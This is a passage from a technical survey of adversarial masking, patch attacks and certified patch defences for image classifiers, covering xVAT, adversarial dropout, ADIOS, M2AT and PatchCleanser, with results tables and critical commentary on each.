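A 32-by-32-pixel image has 2^1,024 possible masks, too many to test one by one, and gradient methods cannot search them directly because each mask entry is either zero or one. Yang and Ji make the search continuous in two stages.

First, they give each pixel j a probability π_j that the mask keeps it, and treat the mask as a set of independent coin flips (Bernoulli variables). The average of any function is at most its maximum, so raising the average raises a lower bound on the quantity they want:

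max over z of F(z) ≥ average of F(z) when each z_j is 1 with probability π_j

The penalty term becomes λ times the sum of the π_j, which is differentiable. The average divergence is still intractable to compute exactly, because that would require running the classifier on every possible mask.

The second stage replaces the coin flips with the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, devised for removing unneeded weights from a network. Each pixel has a parameter log α, and a high value means that the mask will probably keep the pixel. To sample a mask value, one draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes:

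s = σ( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β )

z = min(1, max(0, s · (ζ − γ) + γ))

Yang and Ji use β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. The value s follows the older concrete distribution and always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it is never exactly zero, as Louizos and colleagues explain. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it, so that exact zeros and ones occur with positive probability. All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on log α. For any given u, z is a deterministic function of log α, so the gradient of the classifier's output can be backpropagated to log α. Other ways of getting a gradient through a random binary choice are either biased or very noisy.

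The probability that a pixel's mask value is not zero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ( log α − β · log(−γ/ζ) )

For log α = 0, this is σ(0 + 2/3 × 2.398) = σ(1.599), or about 0.83. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.6. A draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036. Stretching changes s to −0.057, and clipping then gives z = 0, which sets the pixel to 0. A draw of u = 0.5 gives z = 0.5, which halves the pixel to 0.3, and a draw of u = 0.9 gives z = 1, which leaves it at 0.6.

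The table shows how often each outcome occurs for three values of log α.

| log α | Deleted (z = 0) | Dimmed (0 < z < 1) | Kept in full (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

At log α = 0, the mask dims far more pixels than it deletes, and the penalty counts a dimmed pixel as kept. The classifier's gradient passes back only through the dimmed pixels. At u = 0.5, raising log α by 0.1 raises z by about 0.045, but at u = 0.1 or 0.9 a small change in log α does not change z. The penalty's gradient does not depend on u, so it reaches every pixel at every step.

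### One mask per image or one generator for all

Yang and Ji tried two ways of choosing log α. In the version they call transductive, every training image has its own parameters, one per pixel. For 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 51 million parameters, and they cannot be used for images outside the training set. In the inductive version, a small network called a generator takes an image and outputs log α for every pixel. The generator is a single 3-by-3 convolutional filter, with 27 weights for a colour image, and it works on any image.

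In both versions, each training step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. The forward pass samples a mask, applies it and computes the loss. The backward pass gives the gradient of the divergence with respect to the classifier's weights and, through z, with respect to the mask's parameters. The classifier's weights are then updated to lower the divergence, and the mask's parameters to raise it. VAT cannot combine the two updates, because it computes its noise with a backward pass. It needs one forward and backward pass to find the noise and another to train on it, and Yang and Ji note that differentiating through noise computed this way is unstable.

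xVAT takes less computation than PGD training, but it trains the classifier against a much weaker attack. In PGD training, the attack takes many steps against the current classifier on every batch, while xVAT updates the mask's parameters with only one small step per batch.

### What a zero means

A mask, like any multiplicative change, leaves zeros unchanged. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a mask could delete parts of an MNIST digit's strokes but could not change the black background, so Yang and Ji rescaled the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Black is then −0.5, and a mask value of 0 turns both black and white pixels mid-grey.

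The effect of deleting a pixel thus depends on how the data is prepared. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, values run from 0 to 1 and a deleted pixel is black. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yang and Ji followed the VAT experiments and used ZCA whitening, which shifts every value to an average of zero over the training set and removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Setting a whitened value to zero therefore replaces it with its average, so the classifier does not train on photographs with blacked-out pixels. Undoing the whitening would spread the change over several nearby pixels.

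### What xAT and xVAT gained

The main experiments trained the classifier on 4,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, and used the rest of each training set without labels. The accuracies in the table are averages of five runs, and the last two columns give the time for one pass through the training data.

| Dataset | VAT | xVAT, mask per image | xVAT, generator | VAT, seconds | xVAT with generator, seconds |
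|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.64% | 98.02% | 97.82% | 4.31 | 4.33 |
| SVHN | 94.23% | 93.99% | 94.22% | 54.3 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.18% | 85.82% | 86.59% | 51.3 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.71% | 61.30% | 61.76% | 51.5 | 34.4 |

With the generator, xVAT gained 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. For comparison, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on only the 10,000 labelled images reached 55.44% accuracy, and temporal ensembling, which compares a network's current predictions with a running average of its earlier ones, reached 61.35%. xVAT tied with VAT on SVHN and made 60% more errors than VAT on MNIST (an error rate of 2.18% against 1.36%).

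xVAT saved about a third of the time on the three larger datasets. It saved no time on MNIST, probably because the classifier there is a small fully connected network and the pass that xVAT avoids takes little time.

With labels for all the training images, the methods were close together.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Additive adversarial training | VAT | xAT | xVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
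| MNIST | 98.89% | 99.21% | 99.36% | 99.18% | 99.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.24% | 93.90% | 94.19% | 93.70% | 93.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.58% | 74.04% | 75.02% | 74.62% | 75.30% |

All of these accuracies were measured on clean images. Yang and Ji describe their aim as robust training and conclude that training on multiplicative perturbations can make networks more robust, but they did not measure accuracy under any attack, whether additive noise or deletion. Their results support the narrower claim that masks are a useful regulariser when labels are scarce. A network that gives consistent answers on masked training images may well tolerate missing pixels in test images too, but these tables don't show how many.

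The experiments also don't compare the learned masks with random masks that delete the same share of pixels. This omission matters because the learning rates may have been too low to change the masks much. In the per-image version, each log α starts at a random value with a standard deviation of 1. Training on CIFAR-10 visits each image about 500 times with a learning rate of 0.001. The penalty's gradient can't exceed 0.25, so it moves log α by at most about 0.13 in total. Unless the gradients from the divergence were much larger, these masks stayed close to their random starting values, yet they slightly outperformed VAT.

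The generator's learning rate was one or two millionths. Its optimiser, Adam, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by about 0.1 in the 50,000 steps on MNIST. A 3-by-3 filter also covers only a pixel and its eight neighbours. It can respond to brightness, colour and edges, which often coincide with the object in a picture, but it cannot recognise the object. Random masks have other uses. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), for instance, uses them to prepare a classifier for a defence that covers parts of the image.

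### Adversarial dropout

Worst-case masks are older than xVAT. In *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning*, Park, Park and colleagues (2017) chose the set of hidden units whose removal does the most damage, rather than dropping units at random. Their mask multiplies the activations of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. It maximises the distance between the network's output and the true label. A version that needs no labels, called virtual adversarial dropout, maximises the distance from the output under an ordinary random mask.

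A limit on the distance from a random dropout mask keeps the attacker from switching off the whole layer, which would leave nothing to train. To find the mask, Park and colleagues compute for each unit i

J_i = h_i · ∂D/∂h_i

where h_i is the unit's activation. This estimates how much D depends on having the unit on. If a unit has activation 2 and gradient −0.3, J is −0.6, so switching it off should raise D by about 0.6. Starting from the random mask, the algorithm goes through the units from the largest |J| to the smallest, switches off those with negative J and switches on those with positive J, and stops when it reaches the limit.

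In the label-free version, as in VAT, the gradient is zero at the starting point, which here is the random mask. Park and colleagues therefore compute the gradient at the mask that keeps every unit.

On MNIST with all labels, adversarial dropout cut the test error from 0.53% to 0.46%. With 1,000 labels, the label-free version had an error of 0.99%, compared with 2.99% for ordinary dropout and 1.35% for VAT. The closest competing method, the Π-model, compares the outputs under two random dropout masks. Its error was 1.00%, so choosing the mask adversarially barely reduced the error there. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, combining the method with VAT gave an error of 9.22%. Two years later, xVAT had a much higher error of 13.4%, but part of the difference may be because Park and colleagues also shifted and flipped the training images. These error rates are also for clean inputs.

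The published algorithm for adversarial dropout needs only one gradient and a sort, which is less computation than Yang and Ji suggest. They argue that the method requires computationally intensive integer programming and so suits only small layers near the output. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes a later variant for convolutional layers, which switches off whole feature maps instead of single units. Deleting only one position in a map usually leaves much the same information in the positions next to it.

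### Masks that a second network learns

After 2019, learned masks spread mainly in self-supervised learning, where a network learns to represent images without labels. A common training task is to hide part of an image and have the network compensate for the missing part. Most methods hide random squares. Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* that this makes the task too easy, because the network can fill a small hole from the surrounding pixels. If a bird's whole head is hidden, the network has to use what it has learned about birds.

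Their method, ADIOS, trains two networks against each other. An encoder turns an image into a vector of features, and an occlusion network, much larger than Yang and Ji's single filter, produces several masks for each image. The occlusion network learns to maximise the distance between the encoder's features for the original and masked images, while the encoder learns to minimise it. The mask values at each pixel add up to 1, so the masks divide the image between them.

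One mask could still take the entire image and leave the others empty. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues subtract a penalty for each mask:

penalty = 1 / sin(π · m̄), where m̄ is the mask's average value

The penalty is 1 for a mask that covers half the image, 3.2 at 10% coverage and 32 at 1%. It grows without limit as the mask approaches all zeros or all ones, which rules out both extremes however much they might increase the divergence. The linear term in xVAT only penalizes deletion.

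Shi and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features. They also ran the comparison that Yang and Ji left out. The table averages results from three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) on a reduced version of 100 ImageNet classes and on STL-10.

| Masks during training | ImageNet, 100 classes | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 84.7% |
| Random, covering 75% | 43.7% | 78.4% |
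| Random blocks, covering 30% | 46.4% | 80.7% |
| Learned by ADIOS | 59.2% | 86.0% |

Random masks did much worse than no masks, so the choice of pixels matters in this setting, though part of the difference could come from the amount hidden, which varies between the rows. Shi and colleagues controlled for this on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, by masking each image with the true object outlines from a different image, which hides the same area on average. The macro-averaged F1 score for identifying the objects was 0.332 with these misplaced outlines, 0.373 with the correct ones and 0.377 with ADIOS masks.

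The gain over using no masks varied widely between methods. On the 100 ImageNet classes, ADIOS added 5.1 points to BYOL but less than one point to each of the other two methods. A version that needs less computation, using one mask per step, was tested on full-size images. It added 6.5 points to BYOL but lowered SimCLR's score by 1.4 points.

Shi and colleagues also tested robustness to changed backgrounds by replacing the background of each test photograph with one from a picture of a random class. ADIOS raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on these images and by 1.0 on the originals, which suggests that the encoder relied somewhat less on backgrounds. But no attacker chose the backgrounds to cause errors, so accuracy on these images is not robust accuracy as defined here.

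Masks that make reconstruction too hard can worsen the features a network learns. *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that reconstructs the hidden squares of an image. In a preliminary test, slightly raising the chance of hiding squares inside the box that marks the object improved the features, but raising it a lot made them worse.

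AutoMAE, a method by Chen and colleagues, trains a mask generator against a second network, a discriminator. The discriminator is trained to tell the generator's masks from artificial ones in which a random rectangle stands out like an object. The generator is trained to fool it, which draws the masks towards objects. The generator is also trained to lower the reconstruction error, whereas an attacker would raise it. The method always hides exactly 75% of the squares, so the generator cannot hide everything. With a linear classifier on the frozen features, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 63.7% with random masks to 66.7%. When Chen and colleagues retrained the whole network with labels, the advantage shrank to 0.06 points (83.32% against 83.26%).

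Palm-vein datasets are small, so extra training images are useful. In *Adversarial Masking Contrastive Learning for vein recognition*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024) first generated 100,000 random masks that each cover between 20% and 80% of an image, then trained a generative network to imitate them. The network turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a mask. During the main training, the attacker changes only the latent codes, to make it harder for the encoder to match two versions of the same palm. Total deletion is unlikely because the generative network was trained on no masks that cover the whole image, and a further term rewards masks that keep the altered image similar to the original.

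On palm images of 100 people from the CASIA collection, a ResNet classifier correctly identified 86.8% of the test images when trained from scratch, 91.7% after pretraining with SimCLR, 92.7% with ADIOS and 96.5% with the new method. The gains held for all five classifiers and all three collections, but their size varied a lot. On the first collection, one classifier scored only 1.8 points higher than it did with SimCLR. *SIGMA-PPG* (2026) applies adversarial masking to optical recordings of the pulse, using a teacher network to mask the parts that are hardest for a student network to reconstruct.

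A mask can also replace pixels with those of another photograph. *Adversarial AutoMixup* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2023) blends three training images with learned masks that maximise the classifier's loss. An unrecognisable blend would be useless for training, so the generator must also keep the blend recognisable to a slowly changing copy of the classifier, and close to the originals in that copy's features. Adding these two requirements raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.0% to 81.6%.

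The study by Qin and colleagues is one of the few on learned masks that include an attack. Under FGSM at 8/255, their classifier's error was 75.7%, compared with 82.7% for AutoMix, an earlier method whose masks lower the loss instead of raising it. The adversarial masks helped, but the error was still high given that FGSM is the weakest standard attack. Qin and colleagues also hid random 16-by-16 squares of the test images, and their classifier was the most accurate at every level of coverage they tried. This test is closer to the question that xVAT left open, although random squares are a much milder test than squares placed by an attacker.

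### Masking the noise instead of the image

Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, put the mask on the additive noise and leave the image whole. Their aim was to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. The method, M2AT, computes a noise pattern δ with ten steps of PGD and draws a random rectangle M. It then makes one image with noise only inside the rectangle and another with noise only outside it, and averages the two with a random weight w:

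x′ = w · (x + δ ⊙ M) + (1 − w) · (x + δ ⊙ (1 − M))

M2AT produces the original image with noise of strength w inside a rectangle and 1 − w outside. The mask is random, and only the noise is adversarial. An empty or full rectangle gives weaker noise over the whole image, so the mask can't delete the entire input. M2AT also softens the labels by assigning some probability to the wrong classes.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss from PGD.

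| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.8% | 58.7% | 50.8% | 30.2% |
| M2AT | 93.2% | 83.4% | 80.7% | 56.9% |

M2AT is very unlikely to have a robust accuracy of 80.7%, which would be seven points above the top RobustBench model of April 2026. Its accuracy fell to 56.9% under CW, and if that attack kept to the same budget, its robust accuracy is at most 56.9%. The PGD-trained network also lost about 20 points between PGD and CW, so the gap alone does not distinguish M2AT from that network.

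The small gap between FGSM and PGD is more suspicious. Twenty steps of PGD lowered M2AT's accuracy by less than three points more than FGSM's single step did, compared with eight points more for the PGD-trained network. M2AT's accuracy also held up at budgets of up to 32/255, four times the training budget. Adachi and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence generalises. It could also mean that the gradients no longer point towards the adversarial examples, so PGD fails to find them.

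In M2AT's ablation, masking did not improve robustness on its own. Without averaging or soft labels, it had 89.9% clean accuracy and 43.7% accuracy under PGD attack, which was four points better on clean images but seven points worse under attack than ordinary PGD training. Averaging and soft labels without masking reached 61.0% under PGD attack, and all three together reached 80.7%. M2AT's improvement on CIFAR-100 is more believable, with 69.1% clean accuracy and 30.0% under PGD attack, compared with 61.3% and 25.2% for PGD training.

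### Deletion as an attack

Testing whether xVAT makes a classifier robust to deletion would require an attack that searches for the most harmful pixels to delete within a budget. Deleting pixels without such a search is a weak attack. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), a dark square slides across an image while a ResNet-18 classifies it. On clean images, the label and confidence stayed largely the same wherever the square was.

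*STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that searches for the parts of an image to cover. It adds a few filled, rotated rectangles one at a time, adjusting the position, size and angle of each to do the most harm. The rectangles may cover only a fixed share of the pixels, usually 1% or 2%. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 1% is about 500 pixels. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, and has a limited number of rounds of queries.

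Scattered pixels give the attacker more freedom than rectangles. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change up to k pixels to any allowed colour. Black is an allowed colour, so these attacks include every deletion of up to k pixels. A classifier that withstands the best such attack therefore also withstands deletion of up to k pixels, but the reverse does not hold.

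The same work explains why gradients are a poor guide for these attacks. A gradient describes the effect of a slight change to a pixel, but deleting a bright pixel moves it across the whole range. Changing a pixel is guaranteed to help the attack only if the predicted gain is large compared with how much the gradient can change along the way. The work's remedy is to use the gradient to pick a candidate change and accept it only if the true loss improves. Adversarial dropout has the same problem, because it uses the gradient computed with a unit fully on to predict the effect of switching it off. Hard concrete masks partly avoid the problem because they also sample partly dimmed pixels.

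Judging pixels one at a time can also mislead an attacker when two parts of an image carry the same information. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so the attacker will conclude that neither matters. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in measurements of a chip's power consumption. Power consumption during encryption can reveal the secret key, and a designer wants to know which moments reveal it. Measurements at different moments often carry the same information, and some moments reveal the key only in combination.

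Their method trains a classifier to guess the secret from the power recording, while a set of erasure probabilities, one for each moment, is trained to maximise the classifier's loss. The classifier acts as an attacker, and the mask defends against it. A fixed limit on the total amount of erasure prevents the mask from deleting everything. The classifier also receives the mask as an input, which shows which measurements are missing, so it can learn to rely on the others. Erasing only one of two redundant measurements therefore does not raise the loss, and the mask has to erase both. After training, a high erasure probability marks a moment at which the chip leaks.

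## Patches and occluders placed in a masked region

An attacker who deletes pixels chooses only which ones. Someone who puts a sticker over the same pixels also chooses what appears there instead:

x′ = x · (1 − m) + p · m

The mask m is 1 inside the covered region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the new content. (In xVAT's masks, a 1 marks a pixel to keep.) Unlike MultAV's rectangles and borders, which only scale the existing pixels, p can take any value in the pixel range, so the budget limits the region but not how much each pixel changes.

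### Content can follow the gradient, but position needs a search

The attacker chooses the patch's content, position and size. A larger patch can reproduce the effect of any smaller patch inside it if the attacker fills the extra area with the original pixels. The attacker therefore uses the largest size allowed, and this limit serves as the attack budget.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the patch content p is m · g, where m is the mask and g is the gradient with respect to the altered image. PGD works almost unchanged, except that it updates only the pixels inside the region and clips them to the range from 0 to 1 instead of to a small ball.

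The patch's position is a pair of whole numbers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. Suppose the attacker may replace one pixel of the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), whose score is 2.1 − 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ = 0.3. The gradient gives the best content at each position, which is white for the first and third pixels and black for the second. These replacements lower the score to −0.7 at the first pixel, −0.1 at the second and −0.5 at the third, so the first position is best. The gradient has the same magnitude at the first and third pixels, but the first is darker, so turning it white changes the score more. The attacker finds this out by trying both.

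A 32-by-32 patch fits into a 224-by-224 photograph in 37,249 positions, too many to run PGD at each. The rectangular occlusion attack in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) instead slides a plain grey rectangle across the image, keeps the position with the highest loss, and runs PGD only there. A faster version sums the squared gradient inside each possible rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 positions with the largest sums. Both versions rely on the assumption that a position where a grey rectangle causes high loss is also one where an optimised rectangle does, which need not be true.

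Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, instead move the patch while they optimise its content. After each gradient step on the content, their attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most, if any does. This takes four extra forward passes per step, so a faster version tries only one random direction. Both versions can get stuck where no small shift raises the loss, so the attack restarts from many positions.

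### One patch or frame for every image

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017 as a printable sticker that makes a classifier output a chosen label for whatever object it is stuck on. The attacker optimises the patch over many images and random placements, so it can then be applied to new images without further optimisation. A patch this general has to be fairly large. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had to cover at least 10% of an image to succeed 90% of the time. Another patch, LaVAN, covered about 2% and produced its target label for 74.1% of images.

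Żołna and colleagues fix the position of the new content by putting it in a thin frame around the picture. They optimise one frame for all images, or for every still of every video. Their example of an attacker is someone who uploads forbidden videos and wants to get past a site's filter without spoiling the picture. The frame can go outside the image, which leaves every original pixel intact but makes the input slightly larger, or it can cover the outermost pixels. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and of a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101 video clips.

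| Frame width | ImageNet, frame outside | ImageNet, frame covers the edge | UCF101, frame outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 76.1% | 76.1% | 86.0% |
| 1 pixel | 10.5% | 43.8% | 65.8% |
| 2 pixels | 0.4% | 3.2% | 22.1% |
| 4 pixels | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

A two-pixel frame covering the edge of a 224-by-224 photograph replaces only 3.5% of its pixels. The frame's content causes nearly all the loss of accuracy, since a black frame four pixels wide outside the image lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 72.3%. With the optimised frame, the classifier labelled most pictures "maypole", perhaps because maypoles are colourful.

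### Training on patched images

Wu and colleagues first tested whether defences against additive noise also stop attacks that someone could carry out with real objects, though they simulated all the attacks digitally. One attack puts stickers on stop signs, and another puts a square version of Brown's patch on photographs of ten people's faces. They tested adversarial training with L-infinity noise and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Their own defence is adversarial training with the rectangular occlusion attack, using rectangles that cover about 10% of a face or 5% of a sign.

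| Training | Faces, clean | Faces, 10% patch | Faces, 20% patch | All signs, clean | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| L-infinity noise, up to 16/255 | 94.2% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangular occlusion | 99.3% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 92.5% | 90.5% |

L-infinity training protected the face classifier against L-infinity noise, which kept 73.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, but against the 10% patch it was worse than no defence. Occlusion training did far better, although a patch covering 25% of the face still reduced that classifier's accuracy to 24.2%. The stop-sign test used only 40 signs, and the face patches were universal and randomly placed, which makes them weaker than patches made for each image.

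Rao and colleagues ran the harder test, using patches of 8 by 8 pixels on 32-by-32 images, or 6.25% of the area. The attacker optimises each patch for its image. Half of each training batch is patched and half is clean. Robust accuracy in the table is measured against the attack that tries all four moves, with up to 1,000 steps and the worst result of 33 restarts. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic-sign photographs.

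| Training patches | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random content and position | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Optimised content, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised content, one trial move per step | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Optimised content, four trial moves per step | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

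On CIFAR-10, the training attack with four moves used five times as many forward passes as the one with random positions, so its gain is not clear evidence for optimising the position. When Rao and colleagues gave every training attack 50 passes, random positions reached 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and four moves only 43.5%. That 64.3% is also higher than the 54.9% in the table, which took 125 passes. On CIFAR-10, the extra computation therefore helped more when used to optimise the patch's content than its position. On GTSRB, one trial move was still best, at 89.6% compared with 80.0% for random positions.

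These robust accuracies depend heavily on the number of attack steps. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with random positions kept 81.9% accuracy under 100 steps of a random-position attack but 42.8% under 1,000 steps, with three restarts in both cases.

Unlike L-infinity training, patch training did not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are too far from clean ones to interfere with them. Another reason may be that they kept patches out of the central 10-by-10 square, because accuracy dropped without this rule. Wu and colleagues allowed rectangles anywhere in the image, and clean accuracy on signs fell by six points. With the faster search, clean accuracy fell less, to 95.8%, and accuracy on stickered stop signs was 84.0%.

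### Covering the patch with a mask

A defender can also use masks. A mask that covers the whole patch removes everything the attacker added, and a good classifier can often recognise the object from the rest of the image. A diffusion model could repaint the area instead, but a plain mask makes robustness easier to prove. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses two rounds of masking that work with any image classifier.

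The defender first chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers any patch of the assumed size, wherever it lies. In one dimension, suppose the patch is p pixels long and the masks start s pixels apart, with the first at position 0. A patch that starts at position s − 1, just before the second mask, ends at position s + p − 2. The first mask must reach that far, so each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels long. The same rule applies to height and width in two dimensions. For a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 photograph, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, placed every 33 pixels, are enough, with the last row and column shifted to fit the edge.

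To classify an image, PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the result. If all 36 predictions agree, it outputs that label.
2. Otherwise it notes the most common label and looks at each mask that gave a different one. It leaves that mask on, adds every mask in the set in turn, and classifies again. If all of these two-mask predictions agree, it outputs their label.
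3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

A partly visible patch may control the classifier's prediction, so the attacker may determine the predictions under most masks. The second round keeps this from changing the final label, provided that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice and so amount to a single mask.

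Suppose this condition holds and the attacker adds a patch. Some mask, A, covers it. With A on, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with A on, so the prediction under A is right, and so is the prediction under A plus any other mask. Now take the three ways in which the procedure can end:

- **All first-round predictions agree.** A's prediction is among them and is right, so the shared label is right.
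- **A dissenting mask B passes the second round.** One of its pairs is B with A, which gives the right label. All of B's pairs agree, so the output is right.
- **No dissenting mask passes.** If the most common label were wrong, A would be a dissenting mask. All of A's pairs give the right label, so A would have passed. The most common label must therefore be right.

The argument does not depend on the patch's content, so it holds against every attacker, including one who knows the whole procedure. Certifying an image also requires no attack. One checks that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each of the 666 pairs that 36 masks form, counting each mask paired with itself. Because the check needs the true label, it can measure the certified share of a test set but cannot certify new photographs in use. The three-pixel image fails the check because blacking out its second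 pixel alone changes the label to "dog".

A vision transformer defended by PatchCleanser against patches covering 2% of the image had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images with a certificate for the right label, was 62.1%. The best earlier method had 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. It used networks whose features each depend on only a small part of the image. This limits how many features a patch can corrupt, but it also limits how well the network recognises objects.

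The masks slow classification from 17 to 672 milliseconds per image. Using four larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

The proof also fails if no mask covers the patch, for example because the defender underestimated its size. No square mask smaller than the image can cover a frame around the edge, though a defender who expects a frame can crop it off. Xiang and colleagues handle two patches by using pairs of masks instead of single masks, so a certificate requires correct predictions under every combination of four masks. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches each covering 1% of the image and 63.2% for one patch covering 2%.

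Later methods keep the two rounds of masking. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, and still describes it as the state of the art among certified patch defences for single labels.

### Training a classifier to see past the masks

An image loses its certificate if the prediction is wrong for even one of the 666 pairs, so high average accuracy on masked images is not enough. If each pair failed on 0.1% of images, independently of the others, only about half the images would pass. The failures actually cluster on the same difficult images, so the share that passes is higher.

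Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers with random cutout, which places two 128-by-128 masks at random on each 224-by-224 training image. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, this training raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8% and its clean accuracy from 94.3% to 97.8%. On ImageNet, with a 2% patch, certified accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.0%.

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) train the classifier on images covered by the pair of masks that raises the loss most. Trying all 666 pairs for every training image takes too long, so their greedy cutout finds the worst single mask, leaves it on, and then finds the worst second mask. This takes 71 forward passes. A faster version starts with nine larger masks and tries only the four small masks that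 lie over the worst large one, which takes 26 passes in total. The table compares this faster version with random cutout, using 36 masks for certification.

| Dataset and patch | Network | Certified, random | Certified, greedy | Clean, random | Clean, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 3% | ResNet | 50.9% | 56.6% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, 3% | Vision transformer | 58.1% | 62.3% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
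| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ResNet | 77.8% | 84.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | Vision transformer | 69.1% | 74.5% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | Vision transformer | 67.5% | 76.8% | 97.2% | 97.1% |

Certified accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, while clean accuracy fell by about a point at most. Saha and colleagues also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random pairs of the defence's own masks. Its certified accuracy was 77.1%, no better than with random cutout, so the gain comes from choosing harmful masks and not from matching the defence's masks. A greedy search can miss two masks that are harmful only together, but this hardly mattered here, since searching all 666 pairs raised certified accuracy only to 85.1%.

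Traffic signs are harder, because a small symbol in the middle often decides the class. A later study, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, reported tests on 2,000 GTSRB images with a patch covering 2.4% of the area. For a small network with ordinary training, one mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, while each of the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50–59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

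Mask-aware training covers every training image with a random pair of the defence's masks. Half the time, one of the two comes from the inner 16 masks of the 6-by-6 grid, so that the classifier learns to use whatever remains visible around the symbol.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 32-by-32 images | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
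| Small network, 32-by-32 images | Mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, 128-by-128 images | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, 128-by-128 images | Mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% |

These gains are over classifiers that never saw a mask in training. The study labels that baseline "original PatchCleanser", but Xiang and colleagues used cutout by default, and on SVHN it raised a ResNet's certified accuracy by a similar amount, from 0.9% to 65.3%. Without a comparison with random or greedy cutout on the same signs, it is unclear whether the bias towards the centre adds anything. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that deliberately choosing the worst masks would do better.

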